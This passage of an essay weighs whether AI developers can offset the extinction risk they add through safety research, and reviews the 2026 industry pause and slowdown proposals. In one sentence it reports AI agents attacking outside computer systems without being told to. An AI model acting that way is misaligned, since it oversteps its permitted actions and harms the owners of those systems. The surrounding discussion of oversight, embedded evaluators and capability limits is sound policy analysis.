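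The firm is still in a weaker position than Meg, who takes out as much poison as she puts in. Barry and Cullity think a person can avoid imposing risk by removing carbon from the air, but not by paying other people to emit less. If one boater pays another to stay at home and then goes out himself, the river is no dirtier than if the other had gone instead, but he has still put poison in it. The firm likewise leaves its own 1 point of risk in place and compensates the people it endangers by reducing a risk to them that other companies create. It would impose no extinction risk if it made its own system safe.

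People who care only about survival will prefer a 7.5% risk to an 8% risk either way. The distinction affects what the firm owes, because anyone who imposes a risk has to justify it and should first ask whether the benefit was available without that risk.

### Whether the firm has to build

*Can we offset immorality?* (2016) describes a person who can skip a steak, eat it and give $50 to an animal charity, or eat it and give nothing. The steak causes 10 units of harm and the donation does 50 units of good, so the donation seems to more than offset the harm. But the person could also skip the steak and make the donation. A developer has the same choice if it can do its safety research without building AI.

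| What the firm does | Risk from rivals | Risk from the firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | None | 8% |
| Builds AI without the research | 8% | 1 point | 9% |
| Builds AI and does the research | 6.5% | 1 point | 7.5% |
| Does the research without building | 6.5% | None | 6.5% |

The last row assumes the research works just as well without the firm's own AI. Carlsmith and Anthropic would dispute this, because they think access to the most advanced models makes a company's safety work more valuable. If the firm could remove only 0.3 points without building, total risk would be 7.7%, and building would be slightly better. The two plans are equal when research without building removes 0.5 points, a third of what the firm's research removes if it builds, so even a large advantage from having its own models might not justify making them.

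Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, defines offsetting so that a good act offsets a harm only if you could have done it without causing the harm. If you have to step on someone's foot to reach five people who need rescue, the rescue does not offset the injury, and you have instead chosen the lesser evil. A firm that can't reduce its rivals' risk without building AI is in the rescuer's position, which is easier to defend, but it has to show that building is necessary.

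The firm might say that it could do the research without building models but would not, since it pays for the research by selling them. Foerster explains that some versions of consequentialism accept this excuse because they compare an act with what the person would otherwise do. Other versions reject it because they compare the act with the best the person could do. If the obstacle is the firm's own preference, the excuse resembles that of the robber who had planned to steal more. The firm has a better case if no investor or government will fund the research on its own, because that is someone else's decision.

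Foerster also considers a rule that only acts beyond the call of duty can offset anything. Under this rule, nobody can make up for eating meat by not committing murder, and a developer could not offset its risk with the safeguards on its own models, since it owes people those anyway. Counting them would also be double counting, because they have already helped bring its added risk down to 1 point.

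### Conditions for a credible offset

Even a firm that must build in order to help still has to show that the reduction is real. An offset is credible only if it meets four conditions:

- the reduction would not have happened without the firm
- it lasts at least as long as the risk it makes up for
- someone independent of the firm measures it
- it arrives before the added risk, or at the same time

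If rivals would have discovered more than a third of the firm's methods themselves in time, the firm's contribution falls below 1 point and no longer offsets the risk it adds. Several smaller shortfalls can have the same effect. If 80% of the reduction would not have happened otherwise, rivals put 80% of that into practice, and 80% of what they adopt lasts, then only 51% of the original 1.5 points remains, or about 0.77 points. That is less than the risk the firm adds, so the firm has increased risk overall.

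A short delay in a carbon offset matters very little. Barry and Cullity take Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. They calculate that if the offsets arrive a year late on average, the delay accounts for about four hours of lost life, because carbon stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. They compare this with the roughly 80 hours of life that pedestrians under 20 lose from a typical American's 50 years of driving.

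The danger from AI may be concentrated in a few years, so a later reduction in risk could come too late to prevent extinction. If half of the rivals' danger arises before they adopt the firm's research, the research can remove only 0.75 points. Even when the reduction arrives in time to lower total risk, the delay is bad for people who bear the added risk but die before they can benefit. If the added risk comes four years before the reduction, about 250 million people will die of ordinary causes in between.

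Anthropic has adopted a useful rule that neither an outside organisation reviewing its risk reports nor the people who conduct the review may have a financial interest in the company. The same rule would suit anyone who estimates the benefits of Anthropic's safety work, though it would exclude the company's own staff. On the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter asks why he is comfortable taking shares in a company whose safety he may have to judge. Carlsmith addresses the general worry in the essay, where he says he will try to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave or see the shares fall, but he accepts that some risk of bias remains.

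### Research, better products and a faster race

Published research is the most promising offset, because rivals can use it without slowing down or trusting the firm. Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying ways of making new biological weapons and to advise governments on detecting them early. If that works, it would protect people no matter which AI model an attacker used. But Anthropic's policy lets it leave details of its training methods out of its published risk reports to protect trade secrets, which could keep rivals from learning about methods that would make their own systems safer.

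The companies most willing to adopt the research may also be the ones that need it least. Suppose a careless rival accounts for 6 of the 8 points of risk and a careful one for the other 2. Suppose also that the research cuts the risk from any system that uses it by about 19%. If both rivals use it, the total risk falls by 1.5 points. If only the careful one does, it falls by less than 0.4.

Some safety methods also make products more useful. A model that reliably does what people ask is safer in one way, but also easier to sell. Suppose a method cuts the risk from each use of a model by a quarter, and companies respond by using their models 40% more. Total risk rises by 5%, because 0.75 × 1.4 is 1.05. Companies would probably have developed such methods anyway for profit, so these methods are the hardest to claim as an offset. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have worried too much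 about safety work that speeds up AI, but accepts there are arguments on both sides.

A firm's participation may also speed up its competitors. If the risk from an AI launch falls by 5% a year as safety research proceeds, rivals who launch a year earlier raise their 8% risk by about 0.4 points. In the example, the firm lowers total risk by only half a point, so speeding up its rivals by about 15 months would cancel the whole gain, even if its research worked as well as the firm claimed. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers helped accelerate AI in the past, and mentions Dario Amodei's work on early GPT models.

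### Evidence that safety work spreads

The evidence that rivals copy one another's safety work mostly concerns their policies. Other companies adopted safety frameworks and biological-weapons filters similar to Anthropic's after Anthropic did, which makes it plausible that a developer can influence its competitors.

They do not show how much risk the influence removed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written safety policies anyway, under pressure from governments or their own staff. A policy may also have little effect on what a company does when following it would be expensive. The filters are better evidence, because an outsider could test how many dangerous requests they stop. To count them as an offset, Anthropic would also have to show that the other companies would not have built equally good filters by the same date.

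A company that sets an example can later abandon it, and companies that copied Anthropic's original commitment to pause may also copy its withdrawal. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. He believes it did take costly steps to hold back, but that is no longer its policy. An offset based on a company's example has to survive such changes in policy, whereas a published method remains available after its author changes course.

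### Future people

A lasting fall in extinction risk is good for future generations as a group, but a firm cannot compensate future people individually as it might compensate people alive today. A large AI company changes where people live and work and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Most of the future people who would exist with the firm would not exist without it. Someone born after a successful launch can hardly complain that the launch made them worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed, but the firm can't claim to have improved that person's chances either.

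Anyone who wants to count future people therefore has to compare how likely future generations are to exist and how well they would live. It is also important that the reduction in risk lasts. Research that only postpones a disaster by thirty years greatly benefits most people now alive but does little for their descendants.

### Using past good work to justify a new risk

John and colleagues write that until 1567, Catholics could escape divine punishment for earlier sins by obtaining indulgences, which they received for donating to the Church or doing good deeds. A developer could similarly treat its safety research as making up for the risk it adds. Suppose a firm's research has cut total risk from 8% to 7.5%, and two years later the firm wants to launch a new model that adds 0.4 percentage points. Total risk would then be 7.9%, still lower than if the firm had never existed. But the firm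 can keep the risk at 7.5% by not launching, and because it keeps the benefit of its earlier research either way, that research is not a reason to launch.

A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022) defended a more generous view, on which a person's past or future efforts for others can make it permissible to cause some harm now. Someone who gives more to charity might be permitted more Sunday drives, even if the charity does nothing about carbon emissions. But the speaker suggested that such efforts may not excuse breaking a duty to a particular person. A duty not to risk killing people looks like a duty to each of them, so even this view does little to justify the risk the firm adds.

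John and colleagues offer a more general argument against making up for harm by helping other people. If a person can offset one wrong this way, it seems they can also offset a slightly worse one, perhaps with a larger donation. Repeating this step many times leads from a minor injury to murder. Anyone who thinks some wrongs can be offset must therefore accept that a large enough donation can excuse murder, that there is a sharp line between two almost identical wrongs, or that degrees of wrongness have gaps or go round in circles. John and colleagues find it more plausible that no such offset works.

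Their argument applies to most harms short of extinction. If a firm's model helps someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and its research prevents two similar epidemics elsewhere, the firm has saved different people from those it helped to kill. Extinction is an exception because the argument does not cover offsets that benefit the same people the firm puts at risk. The extreme cases are also less absurd when the risk is extinction. If rivals posed a 90% risk of extinction and a firm could bring the total down to 85%, many people would want it to act even if its own system accounted for 80 of those 85 percentage points. The firm would have to be very sure of its figures, but it would give everyone a better chance of surviving.

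Foerster separates whether an act is wrong from how much blame the person deserves. He thinks good acts can outweigh blame even if they can't make a wrong act right, as long as the person cares at least partly about the good they do. Someone who donates a kidney mainly to feel better about eating meat still deserves considerable credit. A researcher who joins an AI company out of concern for other people may therefore deserve praise even if the company should not exist.

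### The objection from rights

The people whose lives a developer puts at risk have not agreed to it. Suppose an epidemic has a 1.5% chance of killing everyone, and a stranger secretly puts an untested drug in the water supply that will prevent it but itself has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Many people would condemn him even if his figures were right. On this view, each person has a right not to have others gamble with their life, and a better overall chance of survival does not cancel that right.

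The reply is that the same people are in greater danger if the stranger does nothing. Rights against being put at risk exist to protect the people who hold them, but enforcing the right in this case would make every holder less likely to survive. It would be different if the stranger were risking some people's lives to save others, because the people put at risk could reasonably refuse to be sacrificed.

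The reply is persuasive if the figures are right and there is no time to ask anyone. In practice, part of what is wrong with the stranger's act is that he relies on his own estimate and decides in secret. An AI company usually has time to publish its reasoning and let governments examine it. A company that doesn't do this can't excuse the lack of consent by saying that consent was impossible to get.

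Unlike an epidemic, the danger the company claims to reduce comes from other companies, and governments could require every developer to stop. The reply therefore gives a company a reason to work on safety while its rivals continue, but not to oppose a law that would apply to all of them.

Carlsmith considers the argument that a company should stay out of the race because it would want every developer to do the same. He answers that some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint would not bring about theirs. He still wants Anthropic to support efforts to stop all developers until the science of safety is far better. He also thinks Anthropic may at some point have to leave the race on its own to do the right thing, and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely. He wishes he were more confident that it would leave in that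 case.

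## The pauses and slowdown proposals of 2026

In 2026 some AI developers stopped part of their own work, and many of their employees and executives proposed that the whole industry slow down together. A company deciding alone has to take its rivals' behaviour largely as given, but a group of companies or two governments can change what everybody does, so they have better alternatives to compare.

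### From a letter to draft limits

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an "international effort" to develop these tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that without this groundwork companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need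 to, or will have to do so by much worse means. The signatories wanted to make a joint slowdown a real option, which it is not while nobody can check or enforce it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He writes that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. An incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being told to also alarmed him. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and they used that time for alignment research. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian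 governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. At a staff meeting shortly before, he had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but be worth it. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position would in effect let each company set its own standard.

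Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House did later sign an accord with AI companies that encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. It also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

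By November the proposals were more specific. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits on their models' capabilities, and not cross them until researchers can monitor AI behaviour better. Altman endorsed the idea. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), he and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The same day Amodei outlined a law under which a much more capable new model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Trump still opposes broad restrictions, but after Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections he is expected to clash with the incoming Congress, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

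### Pauses that companies made alone

In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects the slowdown to a security incident in July and to early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it wanted the time "necessary to meet those standards". Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

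OpenAI went further in September, pausing training of its latest models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model, after worse results in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

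In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

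The companies justified these steps by the state of their own models and safeguards, which is closer to applying an absolute standard than to making a comparison with rivals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the company's highest cyber danger level if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That definition does not depend on what competitors' models can do. OpenAI also wrote in November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it had gone ahead without knowing what standards its rivals applied. Neither company relied on the clauses about competitors in its safety policy.

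Amodei did consider rivals when describing the length of Anthropic's delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company applying only an absolute standard would stop for as long as the repairs took. But Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that promise does not depend on what rivals do.

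These pauses disprove the strong claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to stop. They are weaker evidence about what a company would do if stopping meant losing its place among the leaders. Anthropic may have given up the most when it held back its Mythos model from February to June, a delay that Amodei said probably used up much of a lead of several months. When the November delay became news, Anthropic's shares rose about 7%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the pause.

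### What a two-year delay has to achieve

The launch rule gave the best date for launching superintelligence. A simpler calculation tests whether one particular delay is better than none. Suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction, that background risk is 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch would remove all of it. Launching now gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. If *p* is the AI risk after two years, the delay is better when

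0.999² × (1 − *p*) > 0.90

which requires *p* to be below about 9.8%. The two years have to remove only 0.18 percentage points of AI risk, or about one-fiftieth of it. If they produced no safety progress at all, total extinction risk would rise by the same 0.18 points.

Someone who takes Bostrom's person-affecting view also counts ordinary deaths. At 170,000 a day, about 124 million people would die during the two-year delay, roughly 1.5% of humanity. If successful AI would have prevented all of these deaths, the delay has to reduce AI risk by about 1.5 percentage points to offset them and the background risk.

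| AI risk today | Must fall below, counting only extinction | Must fall below, counting ordinary deaths too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.9% | 49.1% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | Even zero would not be enough |

People who think AI is already fairly safe have a good argument against a two-year delay if they expect AI to end death. At a risk of 1%, more people now alive would die because of the delay than would be expected to die from launching. At a risk of 10% or more, a modest improvement in safety is enough to justify the delay.

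The figure of 1.5 points is an upper bound if only deaths are counted. Medicine will keep improving without superintelligence, partly with the help of existing AI systems, which Amodei's plan would allow to keep developing. Even very advanced AI might also fail to prevent some deaths from accidents and violence. If such AI would have prevented only half of the 124 million deaths, the required cut is about 0.9 points. The required cut is also smaller for anyone who values future generations. A slow rollout of new treatments does not lower the figure, however, because a delay pushes the whole rollout back by two years. The figure also leaves out illness and poverty that AI might have relieved in the meantime.

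Amodei doesn't quantify the reduction he expects. If "greatly reduce" means halving a 10% risk, the delay passes easily on either count, provided it lasts two years.

### How long each decision-maker can delay a launch

A company can stop its own work for two years, but it can't stop everyone else for two years. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the decision-maker starts in the lead and its rivals continue at their present pace, his estimates imply the following limits:

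| Who decides to stop | Who continues | Longest delay before somebody launches |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Other American companies | A few months |
| All American companies | Chinese developers | Six to 12 months |
| American and Chinese developers | Nobody at the frontier | As long as the agreement lasts |

Each decision-maker has a different baseline because each has to take different people's behaviour as given. A single company has to take the behaviour of other American developers as given, but Congress could pass a law covering all of them. Congress would therefore be wrong to dismiss a slowdown because American companies would otherwise race each other. A company would also be wrong to claim credit for a two-year delay that it cannot bring about.

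A plan can be right for one firm and wrong for the group, even if every firm cares only about human survival. Suppose two firms are close to launching. If the leader launches now, the risk of extinction is 10%. If it stops alone, the second firm launches a few months later with worse safeguards, and the risk is 12%. If both stop for two years, research lowers AI risk to 7%, for a total of about 7.2% with background risk included. As long as the second firm intends to continue, the leader should launch, because 10% is better than 12%, even though both firms would reduce the risk further by stopping together.

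Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing whatever the other does. As with the three firms, that holds only if taking part is worth more to each firm than the risk it adds. A leader that cares only about survival should stop if it is confident enough that the other firm will too. If *q* is the probability that it will, stopping is better when

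7.2*q* + 12(1 − *q*) < 10

so *q* has to be above about 42%. If the second firm's launch would carry a 20% risk, *q* has to be above about 78%. The more reckless the rival, the stronger the evidence that the leader needs before it stops.

### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement that leaves out one capable developer may only change who launches first. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about slowing down. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in October Altman went over three proposals the industry had discussed with his staff, and predicts that it will be hard to get all the developers to agree on any of them.

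China is the harder case. By Amodei's estimate of the American lead, an agreement among American companies could provide at most the first of his extra years, and perhaps not all of it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to protect the lead by limiting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft and copying of models. A longer lead would give democracies more room to slow down alone, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to see the plan as hostile, which makes the third step harder.

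Lifland (2026) proposes a different order in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, development should resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This plan uses up some of the lead to find out whether a joint slowdown is possible. That is reasonable if the alternative is to assume failure, but not if the negotiations last longer than the lead.

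Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on a baseline in which rivals keep building, and it would largely disappear if every country stopped. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would advance AI much further by itself. Amodei's other two reasons would have to justify continuing even if a worldwide pause were possible, and nobody can tell whether they do until he says how large the risks and benefits are.

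### Checking that a pause is real

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model or will see the work begin. It accepts that the company did postpone something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic still decides when its safety work is good enough for it to continue. It has also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities for the first 14 days, but safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research.

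Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a training run had started and which models researchers were using. Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Common limits also require a common way to measure models. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one measure. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, a logarithmic version of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Exame notes that scores are hard to compare across companies because they use different data. Companies can also improve a model after its initial training without changing the score from that stage. Because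 a company could stay within a limit on perplexity alone while its models became more dangerous, Pachocki also wants other measures and shared testing standards.

People also disagree about who should do the checking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the AI industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race. Amodei agrees with Karpf that self-regulation is not a complete solution. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries instead that a regulator with power over all AI would be a single point of failure, and that established companies would write the rules to keep others out. That is a reason to limit the regulator's powers and let courts review its decisions, but leaving companies unchecked is not obviously better than having an imperfect regulator.

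### Whether the extra time would be useful

A pause brings little benefit if researchers learn nothing during it. Amodei makes this argument against the slowdown that some people wanted in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world. Studying them to prevent later dangers, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His view supports a slowdown now more than one in 2023, though researchers could say the same about next year's models.

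The steps taken so far would provide very little time. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay in initial training, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of two or three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept its 14-day waiting period as AI took over more of the research, he expects it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are uncertain, but all the delays are well short of a year or two.

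Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer. If reaching superintelligence took six more generations of Anthropic's models, as Häggström optimistically supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. Amodei calls the waiting period a first small step and an experiment, so its length does not show how much legally required delay he would support.

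Lifland also thinks two years would be too short, because he expects researchers to need many years, even with AI's help, before they know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. This is a reason against ending the delay after two years, but a two-year delay could still be useful. If research during the delay cut AI risk from 10% to 9%, total extinction risk would fall by about 0.8 points, so the delay would pass a net-risk test that counts only extinction. A strict added-risk test would still forbid the launch that followed, because it would carry a 9% risk of killing everyone.
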